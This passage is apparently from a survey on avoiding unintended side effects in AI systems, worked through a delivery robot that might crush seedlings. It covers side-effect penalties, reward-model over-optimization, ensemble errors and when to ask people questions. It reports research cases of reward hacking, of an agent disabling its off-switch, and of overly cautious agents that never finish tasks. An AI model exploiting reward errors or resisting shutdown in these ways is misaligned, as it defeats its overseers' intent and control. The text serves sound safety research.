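With the seedling prior, the robot's route depends heavily on q. At 80% the robot considers only the harmless value and takes route A. At 90% it also considers −5, so route A's value falls to −12 and the robot takes route B. If route B is closed and the only alternative is a 20-minute detour, the robot drives over the seedlings at 90% but takes the detour at 98%, where −30 enters the set.

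Cohen and Hutter also prove that in the long run the agent earns at least as much reward as its mentor, while the probability of deferring falls to zero. The agent can also outperform the mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and an action with a reward of 1/2, and the agent learns to take the better action more than half the time.

These results rest on strong assumptions. The true world and the mentor's policy must both be among the models the agent considers, real rewards must never fall to zero, and checking whether the event has happened must fit within the computing limits of the agent's models. The performance results hold only in the limit, and the general algorithm is intractable. The safety theorem also covers only events that have never happened before. Once the robot has crushed a seedling, the theorem no longer covers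 crushing another, though it still covers flattening a whole bed.

The agent treats a good novelty like a bad one and will probably not be the first to try it, but the mentor can introduce it. If the mentor drives past the playground and the reward stays above zero, this refutes the model in which passing the playground reduces the reward to zero permanently, and the agent can start using the route. This only helps if the reward signal reflects the children's enjoyment, which the delivery robot's own formula does not.

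### Penalties for side effects

Another family of methods keeps the stated reward and subtracts a penalty for changing the world. Krakovna and colleagues write the total reward as r − k·d, where r is the task reward, d measures how far the current state is from a baseline state, and k sets the strength of the penalty.

Their measure, relative reachability, is the average loss of access to possible states:

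d = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The sum runs over every state x in the set S. R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can get from the present state s to x, and s′ is the baseline state. In the simplest version, R is 1 if the agent can reach x at all and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the delivery robot is at either the depot or the house, and the bed is either intact or crushed, which makes four states. Crushing the bed makes the two intact states unreachable, so d is 2/4 = 0.5. Route A is then worth −7 − 0.5k, and the robot takes route B whenever k is above 4. With two beds there are eight states. Crushing one bed makes four of them unreachable and crushing both makes six unreachable, so d rises from 0.5 to 0.75. A cruder measure checks only whether the agent can return to the baseline. It gives the maximum penalty in both cases, so after crushing the first bed the robot has no reason to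 avoid crushing the second.

In effect, k is a starting value for every irreversible change. The robot receives the same penalty for flattening a bed of weeds as for flattening a bed of seedlings. The penalty applies only to changes that the robot's states distinguish, so a robot whose map has no entry for plants can flatten them without penalty.

The choice of baseline causes most of the strange behavior. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' gridworlds, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person. When the baseline was the starting state, relative reachability led the agent to take the sushi off the belt, because eating it is irreversible. Using the state the world would have reached if the agent had never acted as the baseline solves this problem, but it fails when the agent is rewarded for saving a vase from falling off a belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact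 vase counts as a deviation. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

The third baseline, which avoided both problems, compares each action with doing nothing for that one step and simulates both cases forward to catch delayed effects.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, use this last baseline with a different measure, attainable utility preservation. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. For each of them, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the agent could earn by taking action a in state s and then pursuing that function alone. The agent maximizes

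R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, nothing)

Breaking a vase changes how much the agent could earn under every reward function that involves vases. The hope is that if an action leaves many arbitrary goals about as achievable as before, it also leaves the unknown true goal achievable.

In five gridworlds, an agent with this penalty and a model of its world reached the best outcome every time. It did not push a crate into a corner, bump into a person or disable its own off-switch. Relative reachability, in the version tested, failed in two of the five. In a simpler version of the agent that learned without a model, as few as five random functions were enough to produce cautious behavior. These worlds are tiny, and random rewards over their states cover nearly everything that can happen in them, which may not be true of a real setting such as a street.

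The absolute value in the formula penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues chose this because an agent that avoids shutdown gains the ability to pursue almost any goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage that. But the formula can also penalize good changes, such as the robot repairing a garden's sprinkler, because they create new possibilities.

A designer can lower k or λ so that a large task reward outweighs the penalty, for example when a cooking robot has to break eggs to make an omelette. But neither method favors a good side effect that the task reward leaves out. The playground route might incur no penalty because it changes nothing permanently, but the robot would still get no reward for the children's enjoyment.

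Setting λ too high stops the agent altogether. In Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, after which the agent can get no more reward from the auxiliary functions. The penalty for finishing is therefore λ, which leaves a net reward of 1 − λ. At the default λ of 0.67, the agent gains 0.33, but at any setting above 1 it never finishes the task. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed λ with one that adjusts during operation, with a formal guarantee on how often violations occur. It also allows arbitrary scoring functions in place of the Q-values, which are hard to compute outside toy worlds.

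*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) illustrates the trade-off with language-model agents that decide whether to do each other favors that may damage an absent team's work. Penalizing harmful favors cut the rate of harm in the trap cases from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the agents also granted fewer favors overall, down from 77.5% to 70.5%. Automatic reports of downstream errors instead helped agents keep granting favors but carry them out more safely. The penalty was for a harm that the researchers had already identified, which is an easier problem than the seedlings. For harms nobody has listed, *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) questions whether existing impact measures suit advanced agents, because these measures require the agent to observe states that an open-ended environment partly hides.

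### What people have already preserved

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* presents an algorithm for telling harmful changes from welcome ones. The algorithm assumes that a person, Alice, acted in the environment for some time before the robot arrived. For each candidate set of weights, it adds up the probabilities of all histories in which Alice, pursuing those weights, could have produced the present state. It picks the weights that make the present state most probable, then adds them to the stated reward.

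The paper compared this with acting on the stated reward alone, penalizing any change in the features, and using relative reachability. The table shows which methods behaved as the designer wanted.

| Situation | Stated reward | Change penalty | Relative reachability | Inference from the present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the direct path | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Toy train moving around a track | No | No | Yes | Yes |
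| Apples to harvest, no stated reward | No | No | No | Yes |
| Train needs a battery, stated | Yes | If the penalty is small | If the penalty is small | Yes |
| Train needs a battery, unstated | No | No | No | Yes |
| Vase far from Alice's path | No | Yes | Yes | No |

In the train example, the change penalty led the robot to break the train immediately so that its position would stay the same. In the apple example, the robot saw two apples in a basket and inferred that Alice wanted more. Of the four methods, only the one that made this inference pursues a good effect nobody asked for. The paper acknowledges that this may not always be welcome, because the robot could continue Alice's old task instead of the one she has just set.

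The last row shows the important failure. Alice never had a reason to walk near that vase, so the robot learned nothing from finding it intact. Oddly, the robot did avoid the vase when it was unsure where Alice had started, because it then considered histories in which she could have broken it.

Suppose people have walked past the seedlings 20 times, and that they would have cut across the bed on 5% of those walks if they didn't mind the damage, and never if they did. The probability that the bed is still intact is then 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, if people don't mind, and 1 if they do. Finding the bed intact therefore raises the probability that people mind from 0.15 to 0.33, and lowers the mean value of the damage from −1.5 to −3.3. Route A is now worth −10.3, so even a robot that maximizes expected value takes route B.

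The original algorithm needs a complete model of how the world works and a hand-made list of features. Lindner, Shah and colleagues replaced both with learned components in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021), and reproduced a simulated robot's skill from a single snapshot of the robot in action. Inferring what a neighborhood values from its gardens would still require further advances.

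### Over-optimizing a reward model

In language-model training, the reward model's errors are a bigger problem than they look on test data, because training searches for them. The usual method adjusts a language model to maximize

average score − λ × KL

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the original model. The best solution multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(score/λ) and rescales.

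Suppose 1% of the original model's route plans cross the seedlings, and the reward model mistakenly scores these plans 3 points above all the others. At λ = 1, training multiplies their odds by e³, or about 20, and their share rises to 17%. At λ = 0.5, the factor is e⁶, or about 400, and their share rises to 80%.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) derives an exact formula for the loss from training on an imperfect reward. The error appears in the formula as e^(error/λ), so the loss grows exponentially as the error increases or as λ falls. Past some point, the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality of the responses drops, which researchers call over-optimization. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a reward model can be accurate on average and still fail in this way, because training concentrates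 on the responses whose errors are large and positive.

The KL penalty is a conservative default, but it discourages every departure from the original model, good or bad, whether or not the reward model's training data provides evidence about it.

### Ensembles and their shared errors

A more selective approach trains several reward models and lowers the score where they disagree. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes three common rules for combining the scores, which use the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance.

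*Helping or Herding?* tested ensembles of five reward models. In some ensembles, the models shared a pretrained base and differed only in the random seed used for reward training, while in others the bases were pretrained with different seeds. A language model wrote several summaries of a post, and the one that the ensemble scored highest was kept. A larger reward model compared this summary with one chosen without scoring. The selected summary won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble that shared a base and 90% with an ensemble that used different bases. Averaging the models' scores usually worked about as well as more cautious ways of combining them, and taking the lowest score did worse.

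Before using the lowest score or the median, the researchers had to put the models on a common scale. Comparisons don't determine the overall level of the scores, so one model might score every answer 5 points lower than the others and always supply the lowest score. To prevent this, they added a training term that pulls the sum of the two scores in each training pair towards zero.

The ensembles did not stop over-optimization, because their members made the same mistakes. About 8% of the responses in the helpfulness data were lists, but after reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about 50% of the language model's responses were. Summaries doubled in length, except when the goal was factual accuracy, where they became shorter and left out numbers. All five members gave these changes high scores, so there was no disagreement to penalize. Ensemble members tend to disagree near the boundary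 between good and bad examples, but they can agree with high confidence far from the data, where training moves the language model's responses.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove why adding members to an ensemble doesn't remove the errors they share. As an average-score ensemble grows, the trained language model approaches the one that the members' long-run average reward would produce, and the difference shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of members. Suppose each reward model's score for the seedlings has an independent error of about 2 points and a shared error of 3. Averaging nine models reduces the independent error to about 0.7, and averaging 100 reduces it to 0.2, but the shared error stays at 3 in both cases.

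The table applies this to the robot, using two ensembles of three from the nine hypothetical reward models in the previous section. It lists each model's penalty for crushing the seedlings and the resulting value of route A.

| Ensemble | Cost in minutes | Average | Average minus one standard deviation | Worst member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model C, three seeds | −1, 0, 1 | −7 | −7.8 | −8 |
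| Base models A, B and C, one seed each | 2, 11, −1 | −11 | −16.1 | −18 |

Route B is worth −9. The robot drives over the seedlings under every rule, including the most cautious, when it uses the first ensemble, but takes route B when it uses the second. Engineers who train only on base model C would see small disagreements and conclude there was little to worry about.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) concludes from earlier experiments that using different base models in an ensemble helps, but doesn't guarantee that the models will make different errors once training starts to exploit them. It also cites a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving, who found that an ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its actual errors and attributed this partly to a shared base model.

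*RewardUQ* (2026) reviews other ways to measure uncertainty. One is to train a reward model to predict both a score and a variance. The variance captures how much people's judgments vary, which is different from having no judgments at all. Another, the Laplace approximation, puts a prior on some of the parameters, often only the final layer, and estimates how tightly the data constrain them. This comes closest to the linear learner. If the base model represents seedlings separately from everything that varied in training, the uncertainty about them stays as wide as the prior, and a penalty for uncertainty would lower the plan's score. But if it represents the plan mainly as a fast route, the estimated uncertainty will look low.

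*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* builds uncertainty from ensembles or prompts into the training objective itself. *A Unifying Lens* goes further and replaces the single score with a full probability distribution. One of its two ways of using the distribution is robust optimization, which assumes that the probabilities may be wrong in an unfavorable direction. In a standard version, an imaginary adversary may change the probabilities of the possible values v but pays τ per unit of KL divergence for doing so. The cautious value is then

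−τ log E[e^(−v/τ)]

For the seedlings this is −1.65 when τ is 100, −2.1 when τ is 30 and −5.0 when τ is 10. Route A is then worth −8.65, −9.1 and −12.0 respectively, so the robot switches to route B at some τ between 100 and 30. As τ falls, the formula moves smoothly from the mean to the worst case, but someone still has to choose τ.

All these penalties lower the scores of good novelties as well as bad ones when the reward models' scores differ. If two models give a new kind of answer a high score and a third gives it a low one, the answer loses points for the disagreement, even if the high scores are right.

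### No neutral way to do nothing

Each cautious detour adds delay. Suppose the robot meets 100 new features, each of which it can avoid with a two-minute detour, and people's reactions follow the company's record. Avoiding them all adds 200 minutes, while driving on does harm equivalent to 12 × 5 + 3 × 30 = 150 minutes of delay. A worst-case planner makes every detour, including 85 where nobody would have minded if the robot had driven on. The detours may still be justified if the harm in the three severe cases is permanent, or if the record understates how bad those cases are.

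The calculation also assumes that route B has no unknowns, but every real street has some. Suppose route B has a newly painted gate, a sleeping cat and a chalk drawing, and the robot applies its prior for new features to each. Route B's worst case is now −9 − 90 = −99, compared with −37 for route A, so the cautious robot takes route A and drives over the seedlings. With a broad enough prior, worst-case planning amounts to choosing the route with the fewest unfamiliar things, and that count depends on how finely the robot's features divide them.

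The worst-case planner's choice even depends on how the robot describes a feature. So far the robot has counted crushed beds, each worth 0, −5 or −30. It could instead count intact beds, each worth 0, +5 or +30. Both descriptions express the same preferences, and under both, route A's expected value is 0.5 higher than route B's. But when the robot counts intact beds, the worst case for route B is that people don't care about the intact bed, which makes the route worth −9. Route A leaves no bed intact and is worth −7, so the worst-case planner now takes route A and crushes the seedlings.

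Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noticed this problem and concluded that a cautious planner needs a reference point for measuring gains and losses. They tried setting the value of the starting state to zero, setting the value of typical training behavior to zero, and comparing each path with the other available paths. Using typical training behavior worked best in their maps, probably because the test maps were very similar to the training maps. They expect the right choice to vary with the situation. In the seedling example, typical training behavior is a sensible reference point because every training route left the beds intact.

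Side-effect penalties have the same difficulty with inaction. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road. Doing nothing at any moment would crash the car and spill any coffee in it, so a penalty measured against doing nothing wouldn't discourage the agent from spilling the coffee. Following the road would be a better baseline, but such a baseline has to be defined separately for every task. In language-model training, the original model serves as the baseline instead of inaction, but it isn't neutral either, since Llama and Gemma already favor different answers to what the greatest thing in the world is.

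For the delivery robot, doing nothing means leaving the parcel at the depot. When both routes have unknown features, this looks safe if the parcel contains a book, but it may be the most harmful option if the parcel contains insulin. A robot that has only carried books has learned no weight for the harm of failing to deliver medicine.

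## Asking people, and what an answer is worth

Before choosing a route, the delivery robot could message someone to ask whether they mind if it crushes the seedlings. The reply would provide evidence about v, the value of crushing them, that the training data could not. But people have limited time for questions and sometimes answer wrongly, so the robot needs a way to decide which questions are worth asking.

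### The value of one answer

The value of an answer is how much having it before acting is expected to improve the decision. In the roadworks example, route A is certain to crush the seedlings, but a robot that maximizes expected value still takes it, because its expected value is −8.5 and route B's is −9.

Suppose the robot could first get a perfectly accurate answer. With probability 0.85 it would learn that people don't mind, and it would take route A for −7. With probability 0.15 it would learn that they do, and it would take route B for −9. The average is

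0.85 × (−7) + 0.15 × (−9) = −7.3

so the answer is worth up to 1.2 minutes of delay. A robot that plans for the worst case would take route B without asking. By the same prior, the answer is worth 1.7 minutes to that robot, because it often shows that the detour is unnecessary.

Most of the 1.2 minutes comes from an unlikely case. If the damage is as bad as a 30-minute delay, the answer saves 28 minutes, which at a probability of 3% contributes 0.84 minutes. The company estimated that probability from only three past side effects, so the value of asking is also uncertain. If the true rate of severe cases were 0.6%, the answer would be worth about 0.5 minutes, and at 8% it would be worth 1.6 minutes.

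The person doesn't have to give a number. "I mind" or "I don't mind" is enough for the full 1.2, because the robot takes route B whether the damage is worth −5 or −30. The full answer carries about 0.72 bits of information, but the 0.11 bits that distinguish −5 from −30 add no value on this trip. Many algorithms, including the one Merker and colleagues use to choose comparisons, pick the question expected to reduce uncertainty about the weights the most, so they can ask about distinctions that change no decision.

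Now suppose the person says "harmful" or "harmless" and is right 90% of the time.

| Answer | Probability | Value of route A after the answer | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Harmless" | 0.78 | −7.19 | Route A |
| "Harmful" | 0.22 | −13.14 | Route B, at −9 |

The average is about −7.59, so this answer is worth about 0.91 minutes. If the person's accuracy were below about 59%, the answer would be worth nothing, because the robot would take route A whatever the person said.

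### Using one answer on many trips

A question that takes 5 minutes of someone's time isn't worth asking for a single trip, because the answer is worth only 1.2 minutes. But if the company's robots will meet ten similar beds, one per trip, and the same answer applies to all of them, it is worth 12 minutes. The answer is also worth 12 minutes if the trips continue indefinitely and each one has a 90% chance of being followed by another to which the answer still applies, since 1.2 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 12.

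Repeated trips past the *same* bed have the opposite effect. If the first trip destroys the bed permanently, later trips on route A do no further damage and save 2 minutes each. Over n trips, a perfect answer at the start is worth

0.12 × max(5 − 2n, 0) + 0.03 × max(30 − 2n, 0)

This is 1.2 minutes for one trip, 0.9 for two, 0.3 for ten and zero for 15 or more. By then the time saved outweighs even the severe case, so the robot would crush the bed whatever people said. That conclusion depends on −30 being the worst possible value. The company took that figure from its record of other side effects, and a gardener might give a much lower one.

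The robot can't do any of these calculations until it has a term for crushed seedlings. Quiggin (2016), in *The value of information and the value of awareness*, distinguishes these two values, and the example shows why they differ. By the robot's later prior, discovering the seedlings is worth nothing in itself, because the robot takes route A either way; it only lets the robot ask a question worth 1.2 minutes. If 8% of side effects were severe, an unaware robot would still take route A, which would then be worth −10, while an aware one would switch to route B, worth −9. Awareness would then be worth 1 minute, and a perfect answer would add another 1.6 minutes.

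### Teaching a missing feature by hand

A yes-or-no question works only if the robot can already detect the feature. When a person pushes a robot arm in a way that its known features don't account for, the robot may have no measurement that corresponds to what the person wants. The person could demonstrate the whole task again, but each demonstration would have to teach the robot both what the feature is and how much it matters.

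*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021) separates these two lessons. The robot asks for feature traces, in which the person moves the robot's arm from a position where the missing feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach closeness to a laptop, for example, the person holds the arm above the laptop and moves it away, then repeats this in other directions and from other heights.

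A neural network learns to give each position s a feature value φ(s) between 0 and 1. Earlier positions in a trace should have higher values than later ones, so the network fits

P(s ranks above s′) = e^φ(s) / (e^φ(s) + e^φ(s′))

This is the Bradley-Terry model again, applied to the strength of a feature instead of to preferences. The traces in the experiments averaged 39 positions, which gives 741 ordered pairs per trace. The network also learns that all the starting positions have about the same value, as do all the final ones, which puts the traces on a common scale. Ten traces produce about 7,500 comparisons, although many of them overlap heavily. In the 2022 version, Bobu and colleagues say they don't ask people to score positions with numbers because the robot would need a very large set of scores and people are unreliable at giving them.

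The unexplained push then sets the new feature's first weight. Suppose closeness to the laptop added up to 6 along the planned motion and to 2 along the motion after the push, a change of −4. With a step size of 0.5, the cost per unit of closeness rises from 0 to

0 − 0.5 × (−4) = 2

and the robot plans a new motion. The feature rests on thousands of comparisons, but its first weight rests on one push and a step size that an engineer chose.

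Bobu and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm with seven joints. An expert taught it six features, and the researchers compared the learned values with the true ones at 10,000 positions, many of them far from the traces. The errors were small compared with those of an untrained network and generally fell with more traces. For the hardest feature, which penalized passing between two objects, the learned values had only roughly the right shape.

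The positions of the joints and objects were correlated with the orientation of the gripper in the traces, so the network had trouble when it received both. The researchers therefore gave it only one of the two. They knew which one each feature depended on, but a robot in someone's home may not have that information.

In three tasks, each with one missing feature, the method learned a reward closer to the true one than a neural network trained on full demonstrations did. This held for every amount of data tested, and the overall difference was statistically significant (p < 0.0001).

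Then 12 people with technical backgrounds taught three features to a simulated arm, using ten traces per feature. Their features were far better than untrained ones (p < 0.0001). They did not differ significantly from the expert's features (p = 0.096), though a study this small could easily miss a real difference. Rewards built on the participants' features also beat those learned from demonstrations, even though an expert had given the demonstrations on the physical arm.

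However, the researchers told the participants which features to teach, and an expert supplied the corrections that set the weights. The study shows that people can teach a feature once somebody has pointed it out. In the 2022 version, where the robot learned every feature from scratch, the advantage over demonstrations was less clear when novices taught the robot.

*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences* does not use a list of features. Its method trains an ensemble of reward networks on all three kinds of feedback, and the robot asks people to rank motions chosen to reduce its uncertainty the most. People therefore don't have to name features, but engineers have no separate weight for each feature to inspect.

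### Choosing which side effects to ask about

A robot can often detect many features without knowing which it may change. Zhang, Durfee and Singh, in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (2018), sort features into free (the robot may change them), locked (it must not) and unknown (it treats them as locked until someone gives permission). The robot can ask one question about at most k unknown features.

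The robot first discards features that no answer could make relevant. To do this, it works out the best plan assuming it may change every feature it is unsure about. It then rules out changes to the features that plan alters, finds the next best plan, and repeats until no new features appear. If none of these plans affects a certain hedge, the robot has no reason to ask about it.

It then chooses the question with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much better the robot could have done by asking a different question of the same size. Suppose the permitted route takes 15 minutes, a shortcut across the seedlings takes 6, and another across a lawn takes 7. The robot can ask about only one shortcut. If it asks about the seedlings, the worst case is that only the lawn was free, and it loses 15 − 7 = 8 minutes. If it asks about the lawn, the worst case is that only the seedlings were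 free, and it loses 15 − 6 = 9 minutes, so it asks about the seedlings.

This rule ignores probabilities. If people would allow the seedling shortcut 10% of the time and the lawn shortcut 90% of the time, asking about the seedlings saves 0.9 minutes on average and asking about the lawn saves 7.2. Minimax regret makes more sense when the robot has no idea how people will answer.

Zhang and colleagues ran 1,500 trials on a small grid with ten carpets that the robot might not be allowed to dirty. Their algorithm matched an exhaustive search wherever they could run one. Its advantage over a simpler heuristic was largest when the robot could ask about four of ten relevant carpets and disappeared when it could ask about nearly all of them.

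Regret also avoids the problem worst-case planning had in the previous section, where counting intact beds instead of crushed ones changed the robot's choice. Route A's maximum regret is 28 minutes, if the damage is severe, and route B's is 2, if nobody minds. Counting intact beds adds the same amount to both routes, so the difference between them stays the same and the robot takes route B either way. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) reports experiments in which minimax-regret policies came much closer than worst-case policies to the best policy under the person's true reward.

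Sometimes the robot has no permitted route to begin with. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) looks for the order of questions expected to find a safe plan, or show that none exists, soonest. In its example, adapted here to the delivery robot, both shortcuts start at the same gate, then one crosses the seedlings and the other crosses the lawn. The robot has a 50% chance of permission for the gate, 60% for the seedlings and 60% for the lawn. If it starts with the seedlings because a yes is more likely, it needs 2.24 questions on average. If it starts with the gate, it needs 1.7, because a no rules out both shortcuts.

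A permission is not a weight, however. If someone says no to the seedlings, this robot will take a five-hour detour to avoid them.

### Turning approval into a penalty

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) lets people limit how much the robot gives up to avoid a side effect. The robot keeps its original reward and learns a separate penalty from feedback. It then looks for the plan with the lowest penalty among those whose original value is within a set amount, called the slack, of the best. For the delivery robot, avoiding the seedlings requires a slack of 9 − 7 = 2 minutes. With any less, it takes route A however large the penalty is.

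One study compared several kinds of feedback in two simulations, one with a robot that pushes a box across a rug and one with a car that splashes pedestrians. In one kind, a person states the exact penalty for randomly chosen actions. In others, the person only approves or disapproves, corrects the robot while watching it, or demonstrates the task. A statistical model extends the feedback to situations the person hasn't judged.

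Corrections needed the fewest examples. Exact penalties and strict approval, in which the person rejects every harmful action, also reduced the damage substantially after 500 queries. Adding more demonstrations did not always reduce the damage much further, because they gave the robot no information about places the demonstrator never went.

A robot can learn little about the size of a harm from approval alone. The experiments gave every rejected action the largest penalty in the problem, so a robot that learned this way would assign −30 to the seedlings even if their true value were −5. On the current trip, it takes route B with either value. But if route B were closed and the only alternative took 20 minutes, it would take the detour even though, at a true value of −5, crushing the seedlings would be better by 8 minutes.

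The robot also has to be able to represent the features that the feedback depends on. When the researchers removed the type of floor from the box-pushing robot's description of its surroundings, the robot could not tell when an action was harmful and when the same action was fine, and it learned poorly. Where the damage is unavoidable or the robot cannot learn, Saisubramanian and colleagues suggest that the person change the environment instead. A gardener could put a low fence around the bed, so that the robot would need no weight for seedlings.

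### Asking which meaning is intended

A learner can sometimes find a useful question to ask without a list of features. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes a classifier that has seen cows only on grass and camels only on sand. It could have learned to recognize either the animals or the backgrounds, and both would fit the training data perfectly. One labeled picture of a cow in the desert would show which was intended.

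Their method, DivDis, trains a network with several outputs, called heads. Every head must classify the labeled examples correctly. On unlabeled examples from the new setting, training makes the heads' predictions as close to statistically independent as possible. Rewarding disagreement alone would not work, because one head could give the opposite of another's answer while relying on the same feature. A person then labels the examples on which the heads disagree most, and the method keeps the head that classifies the most of them correctly.

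In one test, the training pictures showed waterbirds only over water and land birds only over land. On the worst-classified combination of bird and background, an ordinary ensemble of two networks was 34.8% accurate, and using new labels to choose the better network raised this only to 36%. DivDis scored 82.4%. With four new labels, it also beat two methods that retrained on 128. Labels are therefore most useful when the candidates already represent different interpretations.

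DivDis is not always the best choice. When the researchers used group labels to tune the methods on a dataset of celebrity photographs, DivDis scored 55% on the worst group and the best alternative scored 81.1%. Without those labels, that alternative fell to 40.6%, while DivDis stayed at 55%.

Stuart Armstrong and his co-workers apply a similar idea to rewards. They call it concept extrapolation and propose it as a response to model splintering. They test it on CoinRun, a game in which a character avoids obstacles to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reported that an agent trained with the coin always at the right-hand end often runs to the end and misses the coin when it is elsewhere. This happened less often when some training levels had the coin in a random place.

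In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) kept the coin at the end of each level during training. Their agent then explored 50 new levels without reward. From this, their proprietary algorithm produced two candidate rewards, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand side. A person could look at a typical high-scoring image for each and pick the intended one. The table shows how often four agents got the coin in 50,000 new levels.

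| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right at random | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| Maximizes the average of both candidate rewards | 65.42% |
| Uses the reward that the person picked | 71.70% |

Finding the two candidates improved the result by about 6 percentage points even without an answer, and one bit of human feedback added another 6. The game is a favorable case, because the intended reward was one of only two candidates.

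Both methods also need unlabeled examples for which the possible meanings imply different labels. For the delivery robot, these would be recordings of routes through gardens. Two heads trained on such recordings might differ over crushed seedlings, but they could just as easily differ over wet pavement or fence color.

### Language models and the questions they suggest

A language model can help narrow the list of features to ask about. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker and colleagues note that a feature varies little between demonstrations when the demonstrator controls it carefully. The robot compares each feature's variance with what simulated demonstrators produce when they do and don't attend to that feature. High variance could mean that the person neglected a feature that matters or that they don't care about it, so a language model judges which features are likely to matter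 for the task. A fixed template then turns the result into a request, such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and the person gives new demonstrations. In a study with a physical arm, people gave more informative demonstrations after this request than after no guidance or after watching the robot's behavior.

Their later system, in *Asking Smarter Questions*, asks people to compare two motions instead, which takes less effort. Merker and colleagues keep the learned weights for features the robot learned well from the demonstrations, use a flat prior for the neglected ones, and hold the weights near zero for those the language model labels irrelevant. Most of the uncertainty is then about the neglected features, so the robot mostly asks about those. In simulation, this beat standard methods by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a user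 study, the new prior and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward, and each worked better when combined with the other.

Two systems start from what a person says. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) uses spoken or written corrections to decide which features the robot should represent, and demonstrations to set their weights. *Masked IRL* (2025) uses a language model to mark, from an instruction, which parts of the robot's state matter for the reward. Giving the reward network the instruction as an extra input was not enough, because the network could still learn accidental correlations.

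All of these systems use the language model's judgment as a prior, which can hide the model's mistakes. If the model rates crushed seedlings as irrelevant, Merker and colleagues' robot will keep their weight near zero and have little uncertainty left to prompt a question about them. An engineer could guard against this by using a small share of the questions to ask about features the model rated irrelevant.

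### How asking goes wrong

The person asked may not know about the feature either. Customers who have never seen the garden will probably say the shortcut is fine. If 30% of people answer "harmless" for this reason and the rest are always right, an answer is worth 0.84 minutes instead of 1.2. Asking more customers would help only if some of them know about the garden, so it may be better to ask one gardener.

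Naming the feature makes people attend to it, but the robot has to guess how they interpreted the request. When Merker and colleagues' robot tells people to focus on the neglected features, it assumes their answers ignore everything else. Suppose crushing the seedlings is worth −1 and the robot asks people to choose between routes A and B while focusing only on the plants. If they also consider the time, route A is worth −8 to them and route B −9, so they pick route A about 73% of the time. A robot that thinks they ignored the time will conclude that crushing the seedlings is worth +1.

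What a robot learns from a yes or no also depends on the person's threshold for acceptable harm, and a question like "Is this acceptable?" leaves each person to choose their own. In the simulations by Saisubramanian and colleagues, a lenient threshold ruled out only severe harm, so the robot never learned about mild harm. A strict threshold ruled out both, so the robot could not tell them apart.

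People may also disagree for good reasons. Suppose seven out of ten residents don't mind the damage to the seedlings and three consider it as bad as a 10-minute delay. A robot that follows the majority treats the damage as harmless and takes route A. But the average value of the damage is −3, which makes route A worth −10, so a robot that uses the average takes route B. More answers would make the estimates of both the majority view and the average more precise, but wouldn't settle which one the robot should use. Whom to ask also matters, because customers gain from a faster delivery and gardeners bear the damage.

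Even good questions can become a burden when there are too many of them. Zhang and colleagues reject asking about every unknown feature as "unbearably tedious", and Saisubramanian and colleagues used up to 7,000 queries in a simulation on a 15-by-15 grid. If each question takes someone 2 minutes and every new feature resembles the seedlings, asking about 100 features takes 200 minutes and saves 120. Asking is then worthwhile only if the robot can use each answer at least twice.

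The reply may also come too late. If the robot has to wait at the depot, a delay of more than 1.2 minutes cancels the benefit of even a perfect answer. Corrections usually arrive after some damage has happened, and Saisubramanian and colleagues limit their method to side effects that are undesirable but not catastrophic. Zhang and colleagues' robot would take route B until it had permission, adding an expected half a minute per trip compared with route A. If both routes begin on the same street, the robot can send the question as it leaves the depot, and it loses no time unless it reaches the turn before the reply arrives.
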